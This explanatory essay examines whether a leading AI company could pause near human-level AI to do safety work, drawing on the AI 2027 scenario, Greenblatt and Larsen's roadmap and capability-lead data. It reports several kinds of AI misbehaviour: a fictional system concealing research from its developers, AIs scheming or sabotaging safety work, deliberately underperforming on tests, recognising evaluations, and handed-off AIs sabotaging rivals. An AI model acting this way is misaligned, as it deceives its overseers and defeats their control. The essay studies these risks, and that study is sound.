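# Whether a leading AI developer could spend its lead on safety near human-level AI

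## What spending a lead on safety means

Spending a lead on safety is a proposed strategy for the leading AI company. The company slows or pauses development as its systems approach human level, uses the time to make them safe, and resumes full speed before a rival overtakes it. Many near-term plans for reducing the risk from AI assume that some company could and would do this.

Suppose a company is six months ahead, meaning that its nearest rival now has roughly the systems the company had six months ago. The company stops training stronger systems for five months. Customers keep using the existing ones, while the company moves the freed researchers and computers to safety work: getting the systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, finding ways to inspect what happens inside them, and testing them. If the rival takes as long as the leader did to make the same progress, then after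 five months it has roughly the systems the leader had one month before the pause. The leader then resumes training with a one-month lead.

A leader that slows down instead of stopping spends the same six months more gradually. If it worked at half speed, the rival would take a year to catch up. By then the leader would be six months behind its original schedule, as it would be after a six-month pause.

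### Human level and the takeoff period

Human-level AI here means an AI that can do the work of skilled human researchers, including building better AI. AI reaches this level between two milestones in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), published by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The time between them is the takeoff period, which the project estimates at 18 months for a developer going at full speed.

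The economist Li Gan built a model around that estimate in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Gan scores capability on an index, with the Automated Coder at 0 and top-expert-dominating AI at 1. In the model, the developer needs about 15 months for the first half of the index and about three for the second. The second half is faster because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that, given the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast with the AI at 1 as with the AI at 0. These numbers describe a scenario, since nobody has observed a takeoff period.

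### Lead, capability gap and catch-up time

Three quantities are easy to run together when people talk about one developer being ahead of another.

The lead is the number of months since the leading developer reached the capability its nearest rival has now. The capability gap is the difference between the two developers on some scale of capability. The faster capability is growing, the fewer months a given gap represents. In Gan's model, the first tenth of the index takes about six months at full speed, and the last tenth takes about ten days. A rival following the same path six months behind the leader trails by about 0.06 on the index when the leader reaches the Automated Coder, and by about 0.7 when the leader reaches the second milestone. A company that knows only that it scores somewhat better than its competitors therefore doesn't know how long it could stop before they caught up.

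The pause is limited by the catch-up time, which is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped today. The opening example set this equal to the lead, but the two can differ. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, adopts the AI Futures Project's judgement that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The catch-up time is longer than the lead because followers learn a good deal from the leader, and a leader that has stopped gives them less and less to learn. Under other assumptions about the follower, it could be shorter than the lead.

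The figure of four to eight months is for a lead between countries. A company also has competitors at home, who may be closer behind it than the nearest foreign one. It can use only its lead over the nearest competitor, domestic or foreign, that keeps going.

### Why plans place the stop near human level

A company could in principle spend its lead at any time. Plans call for stopping close to human level for two reasons, which are in some tension with each other.

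One is speed. Much of AI research is software engineering, so an AI that automates coding speeds up the development of its successor, which speeds up the development of the next. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario, has a fictional company reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher five months later, a researcher vastly better than any human three months after that, and an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task one month later. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought a pace up to about five times slower or faster was plausible. The dates now look too early, even by the estimates of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario. Its December 2025 model puts full coding automation about three to five years later than its previous model did. But if the steps do shorten roughly like this, changes that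 once took years would arrive within months, and developers would have very little time to notice a problem with one system before it helped build the next. A few months of delay just before that stretch could matter more than the same months spent earlier.

The other reason is that an AI that can do AI research may also be able to do safety research. The later the company stops, the more of this help it has during the pause, and the more closely the systems it studies resemble the ones it is worried about. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan based on roughly this reasoning, for a responsible company one to twelve months ahead. By default, the company pauses once its systems can automate both AI research and safety research, and spends most, but not all, of its lead at that point.

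The system most useful for safety research is also the one its developers have most reason to distrust. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the company's most advanced system makes large advances in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside an AI) and conceals them from the people who need them. The scenario is not evidence about real systems, but it does show why a company might want to stop earlier, with weaker and safer systems. However, any months of the lead that the company uses before its systems can help with safety research will not be available once they can.

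### Where the idea comes from

OpenAI's 2018 Charter expressed the worry that the last stretch before artificial general intelligence might become a race that left no time for adequate safety precautions. In response, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project that got close first, so the promise applied only if OpenAI was behind.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a series of essays in 2022 on how developers might handle transformative AI if it came soon and they had to rely on methods much like the existing ones. In the scenario he described, early, roughly human-level AI systems do a good part of the alignment work. A lead of a few months might then be more useful, because very many copies of a capable AI could do much more in that time than a human research team.

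The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is probably the best-known account of a leading developer holding back. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, finds signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against it. OpenBrain's American rivals were three to nine months behind at the start of the scenario, and DeepCent, a Chinese company that has used a stolen OpenBrain model, is now two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who find that Agent-4's accounts of its own research contradict one another. The company shuts Agent-4 down and trains a more transparent replacement, which speeds up AI research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

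By December DeepCent has caught up with OpenBrain. OpenBrain regains the lead because the President has shut down the AI projects of its five leading American competitors and sold it most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's.

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 does lead to an aligned system, in January 2028. OpenBrain's two-month lead provides only about two months of the time needed, and the government provides the rest at the expense of OpenBrain's competitors. The company also does not make the decision alone. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from that starting point. They think slowing down was the better choice there, but they do not offer the rest of the ending as a roadmap.

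In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ranks plans by how much political will they need. The more political will a plan needs, the more time it leaves for safety work.

| Plan | Time for safety work | What supplies the time |
|---|---|---|
| A | About ten years | Strong international cooperation |
| B | One to three years | Action by the US government |
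| C | Two to nine months | The leading company's own lead |
| D | Almost none | Little; a small team inside the company works with limited computing power |
| E | None to speak of | Nothing; hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, but the gap suggests how much he thinks the risk depends on time and effort. He nonetheless wants most work to go into Plans C and D.

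Plan C relies entirely on the assumption that a leading developer can spend its lead on safety. Under Plan A, an agreement holds the other developers back, and under Plan B, a government secures the time. Plan C has neither, so all the time for safety work has to come from the company's lead over its nearest competitor. If that lead turns out to be a few weeks, a company that set out to follow Plan C is in practice following Plan D, however willing its leaders are to spend it on safety.

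The AI Futures Project has since made delaying superintelligence to 2040 its main recommendation, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026. It describes its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as what should happen, not as a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would have come in 2030 without the delay. The ten extra years, far more than a company's lead of a few months could provide, depend on decisive action by the American and Chinese governments.

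### Five conditions

A plan that needs several things to be true fails if any one of them is false. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* raises this objection to Google's safety plan of April 2025, in which it counts eight such conditions. Spending a lead on safety needs at least five. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about a third of the time. The conditions are not really independent (a company with a long lead will find it easier to decide to stop, for instance), so this calculation only illustrates how a plan can be likely to fail even when each condition is likely to hold.

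1. The lead exists, and the company knows roughly how long it is. Developers see their own unreleased systems but for the most part only the released systems of their rivals. If a company stops for five months in the belief that it is six months ahead, and the true figure is three, it loses first place without having chosen to.

2. The lead survives the pause. The rival has researchers and computers of its own, and it may also learn from the leader's products, hire the leader's staff or steal its models. Some of this becomes harder once the leader stops producing anything new. Some of it does not, since a model can still leak while its developer is busy testing it.

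3. The company chooses to stop. In July 2026 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter which acknowledged that no single lab could afford to slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Experts cited by Fortune (2026) likewise thought that a company slowing down by itself would risk ceding ground to less cautious rivals. The signatories were asking for government help, so they had some reason to stress how little a company can do alone. Still, they work at the companies that would have to make the choice.

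4. The months yield safety. Extra time protects nobody unless research turns it into protection, and, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research buys. If the research is productive, a short delay goes a long way. If it is weak, bringing the danger down to the same level could take years, and no company's lead is likely to be that long.

5. The company can go on safely when the time is up. It may resume building stronger systems under human direction, or it may make a handoff, the point at which AI systems take over most of the safety research and the building of their successors. In the opening example it has one month in hand when it does so, which leaves little time to check work that is itself only weeks old. The safety work might also succeed in a less welcome sense, by showing that the systems are not fit to continue with. The company would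 then have to go ahead regardless or let the rival pass.

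## When a leader would stop, and what it would do next

The most detailed published plan for spending a company's lead is the alignment roadmap that accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Ryan Greenblatt wrote the roadmap with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2040*. It sets out what a company should do under Greenblatt's Plan C. They describe it as a very rough draft, closer to internal research notes than to a finished product. The plan is a fallback if governments do not arrange the ten-year delay that *AI 2040* recommends.

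### What the plan assumes

Greenblatt and Larsen assume that a responsible company is ahead and that its leaders would make major sacrifices to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months. By default, these leaders still lean towards going ahead, and they would accept a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning.

Competitors, American or foreign, would overtake this company within one to twelve months. Greenblatt's original range was two to nine months. Strictly speaking, this is a catch-up time, but the roadmap treats it as the company's lead, and the examples below do the same.

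The plan would also suit a situation where the US government restrains American companies as much as it can without losing to China or sabotaging Chinese projects. The US would then be spending its lead over China.

### The four phases

The first phase, preparation, has already begun. It lasts until AI speeds up the labour of AI researchers more than threefold, or can do virtually all of a fairly senior research engineer's job as it was in early 2025. (Overall progress would speed up less, because experiments also need computing power.) Until then, Greenblatt and Larsen consider AI systems too weak to pose a major existential danger directly or to transform safety research.

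From that point until the pause, the company keeps building stronger systems, but it can no longer assume they will cooperate. They may be scheming, which means pursuing their own goals while pretending to cooperate, and they are now capable enough to do serious damage if they are. The company therefore restricts and monitors them, but they are also very useful, so it gets as much safety research out of them as it can. It also uses them to gain time, for example by developing ways to verify an international agreement or producing demonstrations of danger that might persuade governments to step in. If governments do, the company no longer has to rely on its own lead.

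The pause begins when the company's systems reach the lowest level of general capability that would suffice for handoff. At a minimum, they must be able to automate both AI research and the continuing work of making AI safe. Because this threshold concerns only ability, a system that crosses it may still be thoroughly untrustworthy, and the purpose of the pause is to make it trustworthy before the handoff. The company has reason to extend the pause if it finds signs of scheming, and to shorten it if a rival is catching up fast.

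After the handoff, the AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions. They are also still racing competitors, and Greenblatt and Larsen sketch several ways the race could end. The AIs might find a method for keeping much stronger systems safe and give it to competitors, who would use it only if it took few resources. They might stay ahead of everyone, or they might stop the competitors through regulation or sabotage.

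### Why stop so late?

Greenblatt and Larsen do not fully set out their argument for this stopping point, but it seems to be roughly that more capable AI can do more safety research in a month. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt assumes that if AI speeds up the labour of AI research by some factor, it speeds up safety research by that factor to the power of 0.6. A threefold speed-up of AI research would then speed up safety research about 1.9-fold, and a fifteenfold one would speed it up about fivefold. A month of pause at the later point would therefore produce more safety research than two and a half months at the earlier one.

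The authors think the gains mostly don't continue beyond the threshold, so this isn't an argument for never stopping. Past that point, people would have to understand the AIs' research before relying on it, and a smarter AI would spend its time waiting for them. It would also be harder to control. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Greenblatt adds that more capable systems are more likely to scheme, and that there is little need for them because AIs no smarter than top human experts might already work more than 30 times as fast as people.

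The argument also holds only if the danger before the threshold is fairly low, given good monitoring and restrictions. Of the argument's assumptions, this one has the least evidence behind it, and it would worry me most if I were running such a company.

Greenblatt and Larsen discuss stopping earlier, at the point where the company might no longer be able to control any AI smarter than those it already has. They would rather accept some danger on the way to the threshold in return for more time there. They expect control to remain feasible beyond the threshold, though they are uncertain. In this stretch, they most fear that an AI will secretly build its own goals into its successors, and next that it will sabotage safety research. Either problem would carry over into the pause, so the company would spend the months it had saved doing research with AIs that were corrupting it. Scheming AIs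 would therefore make stopping late both more dangerous and much less useful.

It is also unclear where the threshold lies. Larsen, who stresses his uncertainty, gives an 80% range of 5-fold to 100-fold for the speed-up of AI research at that level. The figure depends heavily on which abilities lag behind. If AIs become excellent programmers but stay poor at conceptual research, where results are hard to check, they might speed up AI research enormously before they were fit to take over safety work. A company that stopped at a fivefold speed-up could then find that its AIs were not yet much use for the research it had stopped to do. But a company that waited for fiftyfold might have passed the threshold long before. Tests would help, but a scheming AI could deliberately do badly on them. A company that stops too early loses months of its lead but can start again, whereas it may not be able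 to recover from stopping too late.

Weak security is another reason to slow down early. If Chinese developers progress mainly by obtaining American models and methods, they will slow down when all the American companies do, so the delay will barely shrink the American lead. Greenblatt and Larsen think that American companies in this position should perhaps go only as fast as China would go by default, and keep the rest of their lead for the threshold. But this requires good coordination among the American companies, because a company that slowed down alone would still lose some of its lead over a domestic rival with capable researchers of its own.

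A company with a long lead could pause early and still have time left to pause again near human-level AI. A company with a lead of only a few months has to choose between pausing early and pausing late, and pausing late looks reasonable as long as it has good grounds for believing its systems are under control.

### Dividing a six-month lead

Suppose a company is six months ahead when its systems cross the threshold, and its rival advances as fast as the leader did. The rival will cross it six months later.

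The company does not notice at once that its system has crossed the threshold. The test results are ambiguous, the staff disagree about them, and the company trains a stronger system over the next month. It then locks that system away and returns to the earlier one. Five months remain before the rival has something equivalent. If the company keeps one month in reserve for after the handoff, it can pause for four months.

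The company could instead do its safety work with the stronger system, which the rival needs a full six months to match. That would recover the lost month, but the company would be working with a more capable AI than the one it had meant to stop at.

The same calculation for other leads, still with one month for late detection and one for the reserve, gives:

| Lead at the threshold | Late detection | Pause | Reserve |
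|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 month | 10 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 1 month | 4 months | 1 month |
| 3 months | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 2 months | 1 month | None | 1 month |

Late detection and the reserve take up two months however long the lead is, so halving the lead from six months to three cuts the pause from four months to one. With a lead of one month, the bottom of the roadmap's range, the company would not realise it had crossed the threshold until the rival had reached it too.

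### How much lead to keep in reserve

The reserve matters because the leader has to make each new generation of AI trustworthy as well as capable, while a careless rival can skip the work on trustworthiness. Greenblatt treats this extra work as a tax on progress, which might be negligible or might be ten times the effort that goes into capability.

Suppose it equals the effort on capability, so that the leader's AIs advance at half the rival's pace. A one-month reserve would then last two months before the rival drew level. With a tenfold tax it would last only slightly more than one month. (This treats both sides' pace as constant, which it would not be.)

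In a piece published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt tentatively guessed that AIs with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. A good start means that the AIs are not scheming and do competent, honest work even where nobody can check it. Getting to that point is most of what the pause has to achieve, so the estimate should not be read as the chance that the whole plan works.

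The AIs could also add to the reserve, for example by negotiating with rivals or persuading governments to act. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that progress might slow within a couple of weeks of a handoff, because the AIs would be frightened by its speed and better than people at arranging a slowdown. This may be right, but the rival would still have to agree or be made to comply, and a leader would be unwise to set its reserve by assuming that the rival will.

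Each month of lead the company keeps in reserve shortens the pause by a month. Greenblatt expects the company will have to guess how much lead its AIs need.

One argument favors a short pause and an early handoff to AIs. If safety requires the equivalent of 25 years of intellectual progress and the rival is three months behind, the work has to go 100 times as fast as normal, which AIs cannot manage if they keep waiting for people to catch up. The argument depends on the AIs being trustworthy, since a fast handoff to schemers achieves nothing. Greenblatt still accepts part of it. In a comment on Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), he wrote that giving up control could well be right even if there was a serious chance that the AIs were scheming, because the alternatives could be worse.

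### Letting a rival go past

A company could stop capability work and accept that others will overtake it, rather than resume before its rival catches up. Greenblatt and Larsen call this option "self immolation". The company would put all its resources into safety and into preparing for a handoff, and offer the results to whichever developer eventually carried one out. The sacrifice would also show governments and competitors that its concern was serious.

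If the company lets a competitor take the lead, its safety work is no longer limited by the length of its own lead and can continue for as long as it has money. But it gives up control over what happens at the threshold. The result depends on whether the new leader uses the methods it is offered properly, or at all. Greenblatt and Larsen think that competitors might well fail to do so. They also warn that a company has an interest in believing this, because it is a convenient reason to stay in front.

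Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that any company would let itself be overtaken, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead. Doing so would be a bigger concession than OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing, which applied to a company that was already behind. Even so, they find it quite plausible that, in hindsight, being overtaken will look like the obviously right choice.

Other options would probably take longer than a company's lead lasts. One is to emulate human brains in software, so that human minds could work at the speed of AI and nobody would have to trust an AI's judgement. The roadmap gives a very low-confidence estimate that this would take three to five years with enormous amounts of AI labour and funding, and describes it as almost hopeless under Plan C.

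### The authors' verdict

Greenblatt and Larsen write that AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of their plan. They recommend the plan as a way to use limited resources, and they accept that the company would sometimes go ahead at substantial risk because waiting looked riskier.

That verdict already assumes a responsible leader with some lead to spend. They expect real companies to do worse, probably by building past the threshold too quickly and then keeping people nominally in charge for too long. The handoff would happen without anyone deciding on it, as events became too fast for people to follow.

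### Bowman's checklist and the case for years

An earlier plan from inside a leading developer had no comparable stopping point. In 2024 Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, published a checklist of what Anthropic, or a company in a similar position, would need to do. He presented it as his own opinion, not a commitment by Anthropic. *What's the short timeline plan?*, a later post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites the checklist as one of the ideas proposed for a world in which AI could replace top researchers by 2027. Its author was concerned that so few detailed plans were public.

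Bowman divided the work into the periods before, during and after the arrival of AI that could replace a person in any job done remotely. In the first period, the company's top priority was perhaps to stay close to the frontier, subject to safety constraints that could be very demanding. In the second, it would use the new AI to help work out how to align far more capable systems, a problem it had to solve essentially perfectly before the period ended. He listed no tasks for the third because he expected governments and other institutions to be making the major decisions by then.

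He wanted Anthropic to prepare for a pause so that its finances and morale could recover from one. But under the rule, the company would pause if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of the length of its lead. The pause would last until the company had adequate safeguards, with no guarantee of when that would be.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the plan amounted to doing the job well and solving alignment, with no explanation of how. In a reply to Bowman, Greenblatt wanted a delay of perhaps five years or more between human-level AI and anything far smarter. Developers would first build AIs roughly as capable as top human experts and trustworthy enough to defer to. These AIs would then have more than three years before competition forced anyone to build substantially smarter ones.

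This is close to the handoff in the roadmap, but with years of delay available. Greenblatt later guessed that a month might be enough for a rushed handoff, but he still thought more time would be much better. In his reply to Bowman, he looked to the US government and its allies to enforce the delay, and doubted that companies could coordinate one themselves. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the government could enforce it either. Even a company with a twelve-month lead, the longest the roadmap allows for, could supply only one year of the delay Greenblatt wanted.

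## How far ahead the leading developer is

The number of months a company could spend on safety depends on which competitor it wants to stay ahead of. In November 2026 the two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were roughly level on public tests. The best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, were perhaps four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Estimates of the American lead over China mostly fall between four and eight months.

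Several of these figures come from the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The index combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The leader's lead is the number of months since it first had a model that scored as high as the follower's best current model.

### The lead over the nearest company

OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and topped the index for about a year. The second-longest lead in Epoch AI's record, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the top model changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

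Those seven weeks are not a reliable measure of the usual lead. Companies often replace their own top model, which makes the lead look shorter than it is. For example, OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5 Pro after two months, but other companies needed more than three months to match GPT-5. Time at the top can also exaggerate a lead, because a model that is barely ahead stays first until someone releases a better one.

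The time other companies took to match each top model is more informative. The table shows this for models from GPT-5 onward, calculated from Epoch's scores and release dates up to mid-June 2026.

| Top model | Release | First match from another company | First match from a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.4 months (Gemini 3 Pro) | 8 months (GLM-5.1) |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 1.4 months (Gemini 3 Pro) | 6 months (GLM-5.1) |
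| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 0.8 months (GPT-5.2) | None after 7 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 1.8 months (Claude Opus 4.6) | None after 6 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 2.3 months (Claude Opus 4.7) | None after 4 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 2.8 months (Claude Opus 4.8) | None after 3 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | None after 2 months | None after 2 months |

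In the six cases where another company caught up, doing so took between three weeks and three and a half months, with a median of about two months. In the seventh, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro after seven weeks, which is effectively a tie.

These are rough numbers. Epoch's uncertainty range for each of the top models in June was 11 or 12 points wide, equal to nine or ten months of progress at the recent pace. Because the models share a scale, much of the uncertainty probably affects them all alike, which would make their order more reliable than the ranges suggest. But a lead of a few tenths of a point is still too uncertain to plan a pause around.

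The leading developers have drawn closer together since June. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 169 points each. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. Later that month, Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place by one point on a separate index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

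Google did not keep first place for long. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, overtook Google's Carbon, and by 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had too, as Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported. Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Intelligence Index and GPT-6.2 Astra 62. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Fable's advantage disappears one step below its maximum effort setting, and that the two models tie on the ECI. On public evidence, then, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a lead it could have spent on safety.

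### From points to months

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and an earlier estimate was about 15. At those rates, a two-point lead is equivalent to 1.6 to 1.7 months of progress.

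By late October, Epoch's revised scores for the same two models were 169 and 166. The revision widened the gap from two points to three, or from 1.7 months to 2.6. The difference matters to a company considering a two-month pause, which would be longer than the first estimate of the lead but shorter than the second.

The conversion also assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. If the pace doubled near human level, a two-point gap would represent a lead of less than a month.

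### The lead over open-weight models

Epoch estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months overall, or six under a stricter test of when an open model has caught up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, puts the delay at four to seven months on cyber tasks. A company's lead over open-weight models matters during a pause even if its commercial rivals pause too, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

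Epoch's latest comparison, also on cybersecurity, shows how much the estimated lead depends on the method. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores 160 on a cyber version of the ECI. GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, so closed models passed GLM-5.3's level six to seven months before the comparison came out in October.

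By October the best closed models scored 171, so the open model was 11 points behind. At the general index's pace of 14 points a year, that is a lag of more than nine months. But closed models gained 14 points on the cyber index in the six months between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, and at that pace the lag is less than five months. Most of the remaining difference from Epoch's figure of six to seven months arises because Epoch made its comparison six weeks after Astra came out in early September.

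All three calculations use the same test results. Looking up the date is the soundest because it requires no assumption about pace, though Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cyber scores are based on only a few tests.

### The US lead over China

It took eight months for a Chinese company to match GPT-5, more than twice as long as it took Google. GPT-5 Pro stayed ahead of Chinese models for six months and ahead of Google's for six weeks. No Chinese model had quite matched Gemini 3 Pro by mid-June 2026, although Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max came within about a quarter of a point after six months. These gaps are consistent with Epoch's historical average, in which Chinese models are about seven months behind the American frontier.

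The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts what it calls the raw capabilities lead at four to eight months. Gan adopted this figure, which is a judgement by forecasters rather than a calculation from one set of scores.

The leader's gap over China and its gap over open-weight models are separate measures, but they are easy to confuse because the best open-weight models have lately been Chinese. In June, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which is offered only as a service, scored slightly higher than the best open-weight model. Looking only at open-weight models would therefore have made China seem a little further behind than it was.

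The choice of tests may matter more. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October with a large share of secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, reports that scores for Chinese open models immediately fell by tens of percent and that the new mix suits expensive American models. Some Chinese developers may have tuned their models to well-known public tests, in which case older comparisons overstated how well Chinese models performed. Another possible explanation is that the new tasks reward models that use more computing power on each answer. If so, the drop reflects budgets more than knowledge of how to build AI.

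A single American company would be unwise to plan around the US lead over China. If OpenAI had stopped after GPT-5 and counted on that lead to last eight months, Google would have passed it in the fourth month.

### What public scores miss

Public scores measure the models that companies have chosen to release. OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Another company, xAI, equaled o3's score with Grok 4 less than three months after the release and more than six months after the presentation. The actual lead was probably between those two figures, since OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it, and xAI must also have had Grok 4 for a while before releasing it.

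In late September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed about seven weeks later. ECI scores usually rise by nearly two points in seven weeks, which is as large as the gaps between companies. In October, OpenAI also published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Outsiders could check the proofs but could not test the model's other abilities.

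Even a released model may be a restricted version of what its developer has. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two are the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's engineers had used the models for large software projects before the release.

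Tests that have become too easy also make the lead hard to measure, because a follower that scores 99% on one could be a week or a year behind the leader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. GPT-6.2 Astra could improve on the ARC-AGI-3 score by only a tenth of a point. Both results used a harness (the software around a model that helps it act and keep track of its work) with features tailored to OpenAI's models. On the standard harness, which left more room to improve, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 62.7% to 70.3%.

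A score also measures what one copy of a model can do on a test, whereas a company that automates its research will run many copies, the number depending on cost and computing power. Artificial Analysis finds that OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. The same budget therefore pays for six or seven times as many tasks, an improvement that the score doesn't measure.

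American and Chinese AI companies differ far more in how much money they have for computing power than in their models' test scores. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic. A Chinese company whose model matched an American model's score might still be unable to run nearly as much AI research with it. This suggests that the American lead available for a pause near human level is longer than the scores indicate, though state funding could make up some of the difference.

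The ability to do AI research matters most for such a pause, and general scores measure it poorly. When GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in September, Lee found that it was well ahead in mathematics but behind in software engineering, where it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. If coding is the first skill to speed up AI research, the company in second place overall may have been ahead in the ability that matters most.

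Epoch has also tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, giving them about the same background information a new employee would get and no human help. They did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even the two models at the top of the ECI fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. Eleven tasks at one organisation are a small sample, but they resemble research more closely than most benchmarks do.

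OpenAI runs its own tests for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in this category, one level below the top of its risk scale, and calls it the first model the company has released externally at that level. This wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached that level earlier.

### Could a leader know its own lead?

A leading company knows more than the public does, but mostly about itself. On 17 November 2025, the best public model from OpenAI's competitors still only matched o3, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, so by the usual method OpenAI had a seven-month lead. The next day, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and took first place.

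OpenAI may well have known that a Google model was coming. To judge its lead, it would also have needed to know how good that model was, and Google had good reason to keep that secret. Each day that Google released nothing added a day to OpenAI's apparent lead, even though Google was presumably catching up.

Suppose a company's public model is two points, or 1.7 months, ahead of its rival's, and its best internal model is two months ahead of its public one. If the rival releases models as soon as they exist, the company's real lead is 3.7 months. If the rival holds them back for four months, roughly as OpenAI did with o3, the company is slightly behind. The company cannot determine which is true from its own tests.

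A developer can get some clues about its rivals from outside sources. Epoch keeps a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic and estimates how much computing power five leading developers use. These data may show that a rival is preparing a large training run, but not whether the run worked. Rumours and new employees will provide only patchy information, and a company that wants to continue development will find it easy to believe that its rival is close.

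A third party with access to every company's internal models could measure the lead much more accurately. The AI Futures Project proposes that the US government develop the ability to measure unreleased models' capabilities, with outside auditors running the tests. Companies might make their models do badly on the tests to avoid tighter limits, but the project thinks auditors could probably detect this, partly by training the models further on the relevant tasks. Models that hide their abilities without the company's involvement may be a harder problem, and an AI could do this if it recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did.

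Many companies already share some information about risks with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The AI Futures Project doubts that companies will volunteer much more, because doing so would help their competitors. As far as outsiders can tell, a company deciding today whether to spend its lead on safety would be guessing the lead's size, and could easily be wrong by two or three months, which is about as long as the lead itself.

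### Will leads widen as AI does more of the research?

AI is taking on more work inside the leading companies. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. One view is that this will widen the leader's lead, because the company with the best AI does research faster, gets a better AI sooner, and can use it internally while its rivals have only weaker tools.

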